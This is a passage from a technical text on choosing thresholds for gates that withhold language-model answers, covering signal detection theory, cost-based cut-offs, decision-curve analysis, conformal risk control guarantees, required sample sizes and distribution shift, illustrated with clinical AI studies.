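One gate may miss fewer errors than another because it is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, or because it rejects more answers overall. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework widely used in psychology, separates these explanations by measuring *discrimination* (also called sensitivity) and the *criterion*, the point at which the gate switches from accepting answers to rejecting them.

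Suppose the doubt scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for wrong answers further to the right. The distance between the curves determines discrimination, and the threshold *τ* is the criterion. If the gate in the example with 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, has a miss rate and a false-rejection rate of 10% each, the curves are 2.56 standard deviations apart. With costs of 100 and 5, moving only the threshold gives the following results.

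| Setting | Miss rate | False-rejection rate | Missed errors | False rejections | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 31% | 2% | 30.5 | 18 | 3,140 |
| Original | 10% | 10% | 10 | 90 | 1,450 |
| Cost rule (*p* = 4.8%) | 5.6% | 17% | 5.6 | 149 | 1,300 |
| Strict | 2% | 31% | 2 | 275 | 1,570 |

In every row, a wrong answer has a 96.5% chance of getting a higher doubt score than a correct one. This probability is the area under the curve (AUC), which Phillips and colleagues used to compare doubt scores. The strict gate misses a fifth as many errors as the original, but it is no better at separating wrong answers from correct ones. A developer who reports only the lower miss rate could present a change of threshold as a better gate.

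*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) distinguishes two causes of invented answers. The model may be unable to tell whether it has enough knowledge, or it may answer too readily when the evidence is weak. A stricter cut-off can fix the readiness to answer. It helps much less when the model can't tell whether it has enough knowledge, because it then blocks many correct answers for each error it stops.

Changing only a language model's criterion is harder than changing the threshold on a score. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions over 168,000 trials. Varying the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, changed both discrimination and the criterion. The two score distributions also had unequal widths in all three models, so a real gate would not show the symmetry in the table.

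Instructions can also move a judge model's criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the researchers raised the share of AI texts stated in the instructions from 20% to 80%. This moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while discrimination stayed roughly the same. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated. In five of six model families, models used the stated share too little before the later stages of training and too much afterwards. Telling a judge how often answers are wrong is an unreliable way to set its strictness, and operators would need to measure the effect for each model and wording.

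A study of brain-haemorrhage patients illustrates why both measures are needed. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive care specialists at a hospital in Antalya, Turkey. All three predicted whether a patient would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the brain that typically begins 3 to 14 days after the bleed. They predicted first from day 1 data, then with day 3 data added, then with day 5 data added. The main analysis covered 201 patients, 60 of whom developed the complication.

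Ay and colleagues define false reassurance as giving a "low" risk rating to a patient who then develops the complication. The study had no gate, but if a "low" rating meant Go, false reassurance would be a missed error.

| Data available | Model | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 7 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 3 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 2 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

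The model made the fewest such mistakes at every stage, but its discrimination was no better, with an AUC of 0.703 to 0.747 against 0.712 to 0.764 for the specialists. It was more cautious, giving a "low" risk rating in 21.8% of all evaluations, compared with about 40% for the specialists. It therefore also gave a higher risk rating to more patients who did not develop the complication, rating them "low" in 30.5% of evaluations, against about 53% for the specialists.

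Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Over the three stages, the model gave 12 false reassurances, against 25 and 36 for the specialists. It also gave roughly 95 more unnecessary higher ratings than a typical specialist. Its setting was therefore better than the first specialist's if a false reassurance is more than about seven times as harmful as an unnecessary higher rating, and better than the second's if it is more than about four times as harmful. These ratios are rough because the specialists' "low" ratings among patients who stayed well are reported only as an approximate share for both specialists.

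The model's stated confidence averaged about 74% for correct predictions and 73% for wrong ones, so it was of little help in telling them apart. About a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. An operator who used 1 minus this confidence as *p* in the cost rule would often release wrong answers, so *p* has to be estimated from labelled cases instead.

### What changes when the model improves

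As the 1,000-answer example showed, a larger share of the gate's rejections are false when the model is better. The next table adds the same costs as before, 100 and 5, and keeps the miss and false-rejection rates at 10%.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | False rejections as a share of all rejections | Cost without a gate | Cost with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10,000 | 1,450 |
| 20 | 84% | 2,000 | 690 |
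| 10 | 92% | 1,000 | 595 |
| 5 | 96% | 500 | 548 |

At a base rate of 2%, the gate still saves 1,310 per 1,000 answers, although 84% of its rejections are false. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the gate is worth having if more than 4.8% of its rejections are correct.

With *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-rejection rate, and no handling cost, the gate breaks even at a base rate of

*fF* / (*fF* + (1 − *m*)*M*) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 90), or about 0.55%.

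Below that rate, the gate costs more than it saves. This result assumes that *m* and *f* stay at 10%, that mistakes of the same kind all cost the same, and that running the gate and handling its rejections cost nothing. It also assumes that people respond to a NoGo the same way however many are false, which may not be true.

The break-even point depends heavily on these assumptions. A handling cost of 1 per NoGo raises it to 0.67%. If the remaining errors are harder to catch and the gate misses half of them, it rises to about 1%. If they are instead rarer but more dangerous, so that each missed error costs 500 and the gate still catches 90%, it falls to 0.11%. A low base rate alone therefore doesn't justify removing a gate, because the operator also needs to know which errors the better model still makes.

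A gate with a doubt score can be adjusted for a better model. The cut-off on *p* stays at 4.8%, but the corresponding score changes, because at a lower base rate the same score indicates a smaller chance of error. With the bell curves above and 5 wrong answers per 1,000, the best threshold misses 35% of errors and rejects only 1.5% of correct answers. The total cost is about 250, half that of having no gate. The gate in the last row of the table still discriminates usefully, but it costs more than it saves because it uses the old threshold.

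Hard rules have no such threshold. If a rule's rejections are correct less than 4.8% of the time, engineers have to narrow it or remove it. Keeping every old rule after switching to a better model tends to add false rejections while providing little protection.

### Releasing everything and withholding everything

A clinic network in Kenya passed all of a model's advice to clinicians, and a later review shows the drawbacks of this policy and what would have been lost by rejecting all the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines AI Consult, a button in the electronic records of 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. When a clinician pressed it, GPT-4o received the visit notes and returned comments on diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the clinician could use or ignore. Trained doctors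 reviewed 1,469 of these records from July to September 2024.

The doctors found harmful recommendations in 115 records, most often an unsuitable drug. Of these recommendations, 67 reached the clinicians' final notes, 25 fully and 42 in part. In 118 cases, the advice also reduced a risk already in the clinician's notes. It removed the risk fully in 67 cases and partly in 51, although the paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated.

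Releasing everything means accepting the 67 harmful changes, and withholding everything means losing the 118 improvements. Releasing everything is the better of these two policies unless an average harmful change is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an average improvement is good.

A gate could improve on both simple policies. Suppose one had stopped 90% of the harmful advice and 10% of the helpful advice, with its mistakes spread evenly over the cases in which clinicians acted. About 7 harmful changes and 106 improvements would remain. This gate would beat both policies if a harmful change is between about 0.2 and 16 times as bad as an improvement is good.

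Withholding the advice would not have made these visits safe. The reviewers found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137. But in 362 cases, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given helpful guidance. A false rejection in those cases would have made little difference, so the value of a correct answer depends on how often users follow it.

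The figures probably overstate the harm a gate could have prevented. Many of the 37 concerns reviewers classed as major were judgement calls, and one reviewer contributed 10 of them. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen, and withholding the endorsement would have left that treatment in place. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the model's advice. Agweyu and colleagues also had no group of comparable visits without the tool, so they can't say how much it changed care overall.

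Later studies with comparison groups give better evidence on the value of the advice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), Penda clinicians with access to AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports on a randomised trial of a generative AI tool with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical decisions improved, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. Withholding all advice would therefore give up better decisions, but the effect of those decisions on patients' health is still uncertain.

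### When the costs are unknown

The cost rule needs numbers that operators often don't have. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the cost of a rejection is hard to define if it has different physical units from the cost of an error. For example, an operator may have to compare a patient's injury with an hour of a pharmacist's time. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base test penalties on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This objection applies more to a general benchmark than to a gate in one pharmacy, whose operator knows the application and the users but still has to compare injuries with delays.

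Decision-curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, avoids choosing a single cost ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains it with a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, a cut-off *p*ₜ implies a ratio of (1 − *p*ₜ) to *p*ₜ. The method uses this ratio to convert both mistakes to a common scale:

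net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ).

For a gate, the true positives are wrong answers withheld, the false positives are false rejections, and *n* is the number of answers. Releasing every answer has a net benefit of zero. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 answers for the original gate, which withholds 90 of 100 wrong answers and makes 90 false rejections.

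| Cost of a missed error relative to a false rejection | Cut-off *p*ₜ | This gate | Withhold everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −800 |
| 4 | 20% | 67.5 | −125 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 85.5 | 55 |
| 99 | 1% | 89.1 | 90.9 |

At a ratio of 20, the gate is worth as much as one that stops 85.5 errors without any false rejections. It beats both simple policies at every ratio between 1 and 81, so two managers can agree to use it even if one puts the ratio at 10 and the other at 50. If the base rate falls to 2% and the gate's error rates stay the same, the range becomes about 5 to 441.

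Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the horizontal axis of the curve "preference" and the vertical axis "benefit". They recommend using a test if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. Researchers can limit that range in advance. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots cut-offs from 5% to 95%, but the researchers had decided to interpret only those from 5% to 30%, where a missed cancer is about 19 to 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Their model did better than referring everyone or no one over most of that range.

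Choosing the range is still a judgement about harm, and patients, clinicians and hospital managers may choose differently. If the curves of two gates cross within the range, the analysis does not settle which gate to use. In the brain-haemorrhage study, the model's curves largely overlapped the specialists' curves, so net benefit gave little reason to prefer either. A doubt-score gate also needs a single threshold in live use, which a range of ratios does not provide.

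Operators can also set a limit on one kind of mistake. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes two such methods for classifiers. One sets a minimum accuracy on the released cases and maximises coverage, and the other sets a minimum coverage and maximises that accuracy. Operators of a safety-critical gate might instead set a maximum miss rate and release as many answers as that limit allows.

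With the bell curves above and a base rate of 10%, a maximum miss rate of 2% gives the strict setting, with 275 false rejections and a coverage of 63%. An operator can choose this limit without stating how much worse a missed error is than a false rejection, but the resulting setting is the best choice only if a missed error is about 65 times as bad. If the base rate falls to 2% under the same limit, that ratio rises to about 355. As the model improves, an operator who keeps the limit unchanged will therefore accept more and more false rejections for each error prevented.

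A maximum released-error rate has the opposite weakness. If the limit is 2% and the model is wrong 2% of the time, the gate can release every answer and still meet the limit. Releasing every answer would lose the saving of 1,310 per 1,000 answers that the original gate makes at this base rate.

With either kind of limit, someone still has to choose the number. If a regulator or professional body sets it, the operator does not need its own cost estimate. But the limit may be impossible to meet at a useful coverage, as Phillips and colleagues found with biomedical questions, and the operator must then decide whether to relax it or leave the task to people.

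Even a threshold chosen without any mention of harm implies a ratio between how bad the two mistakes are. Ay and colleagues calculated the threshold that maximised the share of patients with the complication whom the model flagged plus the share of patients without it whom the model did not flag. Because 60 patients had the complication and 141 did not, this treats a missed complication as 2.35 times as bad as a false alarm. They used the threshold only for description, but a gate that adopted it would apply that ratio.

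A gate can also stay within an overall limit on rejections while rejecting one group far more often than another. Guan and colleagues tested a method with an overall limit of 10% on a data set of abalone, a type of shellfish, in which 8% of the cases belonged to the rarer class. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the method rejected 30% of the rarer class and 8% of the common one. Their own method sets a separate limit for each class, and with both limits at 10% it rejected 9% of the rarer class and 10% of the common one. A hospital could set separate limits for children and adults, to prevent a gate from withholding most of its advice about children while its overall rejection rate stays low.

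## Setting a threshold from data, and what the guarantee covers

An operator needs past cases with known outcomes to learn how likely an answer with a doubt score of 0.40 is to be wrong. The operator can then use those cases to choose a threshold that carries a statistical guarantee. Each guarantee limits one particular rate and holds only while new cases resemble the old ones.

### From labelled cases to a threshold

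Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that works with any doubt score.

1. Fix the model and the definition of a wrong answer. Run the model on a calibration set of past questions and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Compute the doubt score of every answer.
3. List *K* candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
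4. For each candidate, count the answers it would release and the errors among them, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the released-error rate.
5. Choose the highest candidate whose bound is no greater than the target *α*. If no candidate qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

The operator then tests the chosen threshold on fresh labelled cases.

The bound in step 4 allows for chance. If a threshold releases 100 calibration answers and 3 are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 7.6%. With many candidate thresholds, an unsafe one is likely to look safe by chance, so Dong and Shinnou divide the permitted risk of a false guarantee, *δ*, among them. With 50 candidates and *δ* = 5%, each bound must hold with 99.9% confidence. The algorithm in their paper leaves out this division, although the proof depends on it, so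 a developer who copied the algorithm would lose the guarantee.

*Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study that had skipped the fresh cases. Li evaluated two small decision models that return probabilities instead of text. Some of them served as gates in front of a language model, deciding for example whether a request needed a safety review. These gates also needed a threshold, although they did not check finished answers.

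The first version reported thresholds with a miss rate of 5%, but Li had measured that rate on the same cases used to choose the thresholds, so they met the target by construction. In the corrected version, Li chose the threshold on a random half of the cases, measured the miss rate on the other half, and repeated this 500 times. The typical miss rate stayed near 5%, but about half of the splits exceeded 5%. With 800 cases that the gate should have caught, one split in 20 had a miss rate above 6–8%, depending on the model. With 100 to 200 such cases, one split in 20 had a miss rate above 10–17%. Li concludes that promising a 5% miss rate requires several hundred such cases or a deliberately stricter threshold.

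The audit also changed Li's claim that screening requests with a decision model would cut the cost of safety review by 23.9% without adding any misses. After Li included the cost of the screening itself, the saving fell to 4.3%, and the screen added at least one miss in 47% of the splits.

### What conformal risk control promises

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced, builds an allowance for luck into the choice of threshold. It needs a loss for each calibration case. Here the loss is 1 if the gate releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so a withheld answer always counts as 0. If *R̂*(*τ*) is the average loss over *n* calibration cases at threshold *τ*, and *B* is the largest possible loss, the operator chooses the highest *τ* for which

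*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R̂*(*τ*) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With *B* = 1 and *k* released errors in the calibration set, this becomes (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*. For a target of 1% and 999 calibration cases, the threshold may release up to 9 errors. The 1 added to *k* counts the next, unseen case as if it were an error.

The guarantee is that the next case has at most a 1% chance of being both released and wrong. It requires the new case and the calibration cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as when each is drawn at random from the same population. The loss must also never fall as the threshold rises, which holds here because a higher threshold can only release more answers.

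The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. One set may give a threshold with a true rate of 0.7%, and another may give one with a true rate of 1.4%. The operator has only one calibration set and may use its threshold for months.

The 1% limits wrong releases as a share of all cases, including those the gate withholds. Reading it as the error rate among released answers is a more serious mistake, because users see only those answers, and 10 errors in 1,000 cases can be a much larger share of them.

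| Answers released out of 1,000 | Released errors allowed | Released-error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% |

A gate that releases 50 answers, 10 of them wrong, therefore satisfies the guarantee. In general, the guarantee limits the error rate among released answers only to *α* divided by coverage.

An operator can use the same method to limit the miss rate, by applying the formula only to wrong answers, or the false-rejection rate, by applying it only to correct answers. Limiting the miss rate to 5% requires at least 19 wrong answers, and with exactly 19, the threshold must block all of them.

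Limiting how often a gate stops sound answers does not limit how often it misses bad ones. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a newsletter article, describes CRC Monitor, a system by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues that stops a model mid-answer if a checking model's score drops too low. They set its threshold to limit how often it stops sound output. With that limit at 20% in both tests, it caught about 80% of the wrong solutions that a Mistral model gave to mathematics problems, but almost 99.5% of the harmful outputs in a set of conversations.

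Conformal prediction, an older method, gives a different guarantee. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multiple-choice medical questions. The study uses 30% of the questions for calibration and, for each remaining question, produces a set of plausible options that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. That 90% covers all the questions, so it would not apply to the answers released by a gate that required a set with a single option. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 sets could lack the right option. If 200 sets had a single option, all 100 failures could be among them, and half of the released answers would be wrong. The size of the set may still be a useful doubt score.

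### Guarantees on the released-error rate

Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that the standard guarantee of conformal risk control doesn't apply directly to the released-error rate, because that rate can move either way as the threshold rises. It falls when one more correct answer is released and rises when one more wrong answer is.

Several methods replace the released-error rate with a sum. For a target rate *α*, each released wrong answer adds 1 − *α*, each released correct answer subtracts *α*, and each withheld answer adds nothing. The released-error rate is at or below *α* exactly when the expected sum is zero or negative. With a 5% target, one released wrong answer adds 0.95, and 19 released correct answers offset it by subtracting 0.05 each.

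An earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints, chooses the highest threshold at which this sum over the calibration set is −1 or lower. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which this rule fails to meet its target, even though all cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The sum can rise and fall as the threshold increases, so the highest threshold that passes may pass by chance.

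Wang and colleagues instead begin with a strict threshold, the *anchor*, which separate data have shown to be safe with some margin. The margin *η* is the anchor's coverage multiplied by the gap between the target and its released-error rate. The threshold may then rise past at most *h* further calibration scores, where

(1 − *α*)*h* ≤ (*n* + 1) *η* (1 − *q*)

and *q* is an upper limit on the probability that the anchor itself fails the check on the calibration set. Suppose the target is 10% and the anchor releases half of all answers, 4% of them wrong. The margin is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. With 1,000 calibration cases, *q* is about 0.2% and *h* is 33, so coverage on the calibration set can rise from about 50% to about 53%. In practice the operator has to estimate the margin, which makes the permitted rise smaller still.

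Low coverage makes this problem harder. Wang and colleagues show that if a method controls the average sum only to within a slack *β*, it can guarantee only that the error rate among released answers is at most *α* + *β* / coverage. A slack of 0.005 adds 1 percentage point to this limit at 50% coverage and 10 points at 5% coverage. A small slack therefore matters most for gates on dangerous tasks, which may release few answers.

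Lin and Dong accept a threshold only if it and every stricter candidate satisfy the constraint after a correction of (1 − *α*) / (*n* + 1) is added to the average. With a target of 15%, the released-error rate averaged 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical multiple-choice questions, at coverages of 46.2% and 58.7%. Coverage was 6 to 7 points higher than with a method based on a simple confidence bound. But their guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows and does not cover a set of 500 or 5,000 cases.

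Dong and Shinnou's confidence bounds are more cautious, but they suit a gate in live use better because they let the operator say, with 95% confidence, that the specific threshold installed has a released-error rate at or below the target. Wang and colleagues' guarantee is still an average over calibration sets. A method's name does not show which kind of guarantee it gives. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* uses "conformal risk control" for a rule based on confidence bounds, so a buyer has to ask which rate the supplier limits and whether the limit is an average.

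### How many cases rare errors demand

Dong and Shinnou use the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, which is easy to calculate when the released answers contain no errors. If the true released-error rate is *u*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* released answers is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the *u* for which this chance is 5%, or roughly 3 / *n*. So 300 released answers with no errors support only the claim that the rate is below about 1%, and a claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 error-free answers.

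The table shows how many released answers a test needs for each claim at 95% confidence.

| Errors found | Below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

These counts are of released answers, so at 50% coverage the operator has to run about 600 questions to obtain 299. If the operator also uses the same data to choose among 50 thresholds, each bound needs 99.9% confidence, and the 299 rises to 688. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that Dong and Shinnou also offer, would require about 15,000 error-free answers to support the 1% claim for a single threshold.

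A gate is likely to pass such a test only if its true released-error rate is far below the target. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of no errors in 299 released answers is only 22%. Even at 0.1%, it is 74%. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the gate is unsafe. But an operator who keeps running new tests until the gate passes one no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

In the 1,000-answer example from the start, the gate released 820 answers with 10 errors, a rate of 1.2%. As a test result, this would not support a strong claim either, only that the true error rate is below about 2.1%.

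Measuring a miss rate takes more data because only wrong answers count towards it. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% requires the gate to catch 59 wrong answers out of 59. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, finding 59 errors takes about 2,950 labelled answers, and showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 15,000. A more accurate model requires even more labelled answers because it makes fewer errors. Developers can write wrong answers on purpose to get enough errors, but the result may not carry over to the errors the model makes itself.

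### Targets that no gate can meet

More data cannot rescue a target that is too strict for the model. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of answers that any gate must withhold. If the base rate *b* is above the target *α* and answers are simply right or wrong, that share is

(*b* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

The formula follows from counting errors. If coverage is *c*, at most *αc* of all answers can be released errors, and at most 1 − *c* can be withheld errors. Every error is either released or withheld, so *b* ≤ *αc* + 1 − *c*, which rearranges to the formula. With a base rate of 10% and a target of 2%, even a perfect gate has to withhold 8.2% of answers. In 1,000 answers, it would withhold 82 wrong ones and release 918, of which 18 are wrong. A real gate has to withhold more, because some correct answers also get high doubt scores.

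Kotte tested six open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on tasks such as finding names in text, extracting data fields and answering short questions. The tests covered 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target loss, with targets of 20% or lower. Kotte counted a combination as certified if a method could find a threshold that kept the average loss among released answers at or below the target with 90% confidence.

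Hoeffding's bound, the simplest, certified 51 combinations, a bound that uses the variance of the losses certified 72, and a method based on an imaginary bet certified 80. In the betting method, the stake starts at 1 and grows whenever an answer's loss is below the target. If the true average loss is at or above the target, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so reaching 10 counts as sufficient evidence that the average loss is below the target. Certified thresholds rarely failed on held-out data. For the betting method, one in 409 failed over five random splits.

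Even the best method therefore left 89% of combinations uncertified, mostly because of the models' base rates. Data-field extraction had an average loss of 3.3%, and gates for it could often release every answer. One set of factual questions had a base rate of 80%, and nothing was certifiable even at a 20% target. Combining several doubt scores improved the ranking of answers slightly but never certified a combination that no single score had certified. Phillips and colleagues found a larger benefit from combining two scores, but they measured how close the gate came to its target, not whether it could guarantee meeting that target.

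These models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of how often a gate on a leading model would fail. The formula applies to any model. Before building anything, operators can estimate the base rate from a few hundred labelled answers and use the formula to check whether the target would leave enough coverage to be useful.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

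None of these guarantees holds when new cases no longer resemble the old ones. Kotte also chose thresholds on one data set and applied them to another, as an operator might when using a gate for a new task. The loss among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. The base rate of loss in the new data was 40–84%, so even a perfect gate would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of the answers to meet the target.

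Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold after each case, using feedback on whether the released answer was wrong. When Kotte split data in time order, fixed thresholds exceeded the target in 15 of 25 tests and the adaptive method in 1 of 25. After the abrupt transfers to new data sets, the adaptive method failed in 14 of 16 runs at every adjustment speed. It counts withheld answers as zero loss, so its target applies to wrong releases as a share of all cases. The adaptive results need some caution because the update printed in the paper would loosen the threshold after errors, though Kotte's code presumably does the opposite.

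A monitor that withholds answers until it has enough evidence stayed within the target in all 16 transfers, and released 65–97% of answers on data where the target was achievable. But it requires feedback on whether both released and withheld answers were right. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the released-error rate under arbitrary change if it gets this feedback only for released answers. An operator who reviews only released answers may therefore miss a change in the accuracy of the withheld ones.

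A new model version can invalidate a threshold even if the patients and questions stay the same. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested a hosted model called Jev and fixed its version number because the supplier moves its "latest" label to new versions without notice. Li found that even under a fixed version number, Jev changed 5 of 1,080 decisions from one day to the next. Rewording the instructions and drawing new samples had a larger effect, moving accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. Reversing the order of the options changed 30% of the decisions of another model, Laya.

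The threshold is therefore valid only for the model version, instructions and score calculation used to set it. If any of these changes, the operator needs new labelled answers, including at least 299 released answers with no errors to support a 1% claim again. Laya also returns a field called "confidence", which differs by 0.30 on average from the probability of its chosen option. A program that compared one with a threshold set for the other would release the wrong answers without any error message.

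A change in who uses the system can have the same effect. Suppose a threshold gives a released-error rate of 0.5% for adults and 4% for children. If 10% of released answers concern children, the overall rate is 0.85%, which meets a 1% target. If the hospital opens a children's ward and the share rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 1.9%, although neither the model nor the gate has changed. The rate for children exceeded the target even before the ward opened.

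*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* measures this effect on multiple-choice questions grouped by category and difficulty. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, a single threshold exceeded the permitted error rate in up to 47% of trials. The paper's remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group and divide the permitted risk of a false guarantee among the groups. On school science questions, two of the three models then had no violations in 500 trials. The paper notes that this is still compatible with a violation rate of about 0.6%, by the same 3 / *n* rule as above.

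The remedy reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, one of the two models withheld every answer. The version of the method that keeps the most coverage reuses the same cases for several thresholds, which can add an error to the guarantee, especially when data are scarce. This error averaged less than 1 percentage point but reached about 34 points in the worst case on a small data set.

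Separate guarantees for each group also multiply the labelling work. To be 95% confident that the guarantees for five groups all hold, the operator needs 99% confidence in each. Claiming an error rate of at most 1% among released answers then requires 459 error-free released answers per group, or 2,295 in total. Small patient groups may never supply that many, in which case the operator has to accept a weaker claim for them or send their cases to people.

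### One threshold for each model and task

Rafe and Das's benchmark shows that a threshold rarely transfers between tasks, even for the same model. The models choose among declared options, and a gate accepts the choice if its probability is high enough. The table gives the largest coverage at which no more than 5% of accepted choices were wrong.

| Model | Business workflows | Routing of user requests | Social-science texts |
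|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 13% | 93% | 0% |
| Kev-9B | 12% | 61% | 0% |
| Nimble-9B | 20% | 66% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, probabilities computed from the model | 42% | 86% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, probabilities stated in its reply | 4% | 69% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same model with its confidence obtained in two ways, and on workflows one way gives ten times the coverage of the other. These figures are optimistic because Rafe and Das set the cut-offs using the same items they scored. For workflows, an answer counts as wrong if it disagrees with another model's answer, so the true error rates may differ.

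Adjusting a model's probabilities can improve calibration on some tasks and worsen it on others. Kev-9B has a built-in correction that its developers fitted on questions with few options. On the social-science texts, this correction lowered the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from about 30 to 14 percentage points. On requests with 150 options, it raised the gap from 5 to 38 points. A correction fitted separately for each task reduced the gap for nearly every model and task, but it could not produce useful coverage on the social-science texts, where most models could hardly distinguish right choices from wrong ones.

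For live use, Rafe and Das also choose cut-offs by a stricter procedure, much like Dong and Shinnou's. They fix 50 candidates in advance and set a 5% target and 90% confidence.

### A clinical threshold tuned by F-beta

Every threshold above depends on labelled answers, and a hospital seldom has thousands that clinicians have checked. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback that a system already collects. The system is built into the electronic records of an academic medical centre, where it answers questions about patients, and users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Before the model answers, a small classifier uses the question, the user's profession and department, and the choice of model to predict whether the answer will get a thumbs-down.

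Unell and colleagues chose thresholds with the F-beta score. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that users really rejected. *Recall* is the share of rejected cases that the classifier flagged, or 1 minus the miss rate. The score combines them as

*F*_β = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall).

A small *β* favours precision and a large one favours recall. Each threshold was chosen on four weeks of earlier data and tested on 427 answers from the next 19 weeks. Users had rejected 168 of those answers.

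| *β* | Precision | Recall | Accepted answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 13% | 3 of 259 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 48% | 55 of 259 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 82% | 125 of 259 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 94% | 188 of 259 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 99% | 248 of 259 |

All five rows come from the same classifier (AUC 0.719) and differ only in their threshold. At one end, the classifier is nearly always right when it flags a case, but it misses 87% of rejections. At the other, it catches 94–99% of rejections but also flags 73–96% of the answers that users accepted. Unell and colleagues suggest withholding answers only at the high-precision end and using the other end for warnings or further checks.

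A setting can have a high F-beta score and still be useless. At *β* = 4, the classifier scored 0.915, but flagging all 427 cases would have scored 0.917, because the score weights recall so heavily and gives no credit for leaving good answers alone. An operator who can estimate the loss from each of the two mistakes would do better to apply the cost rule, which shows the loss from flagging nearly everything.

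The precision also depends on which users respond. Only 1.6% of interactions received feedback, and users rejected 39% of the answers in the test. If users would reject only 10% of all answers, the precision at *β* = 0.12 would fall from 0.88 to about 0.56, even if the classifier distinguished accepted from rejected answers equally well.

The classifier predicts whether users will reject an answer, not whether the answer is clinically wrong. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Some physicians complained of false information or missing details, but the nurse practitioners may have wanted only a general summary. The labels count an answer as accepted if nobody noticed its mistake, and may count a correct answer as rejected if users disliked its style. A recall of 99% on these labels therefore doesn't show that the system would catch 99%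 of dangerous answers.

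## When the rules do not cover the case

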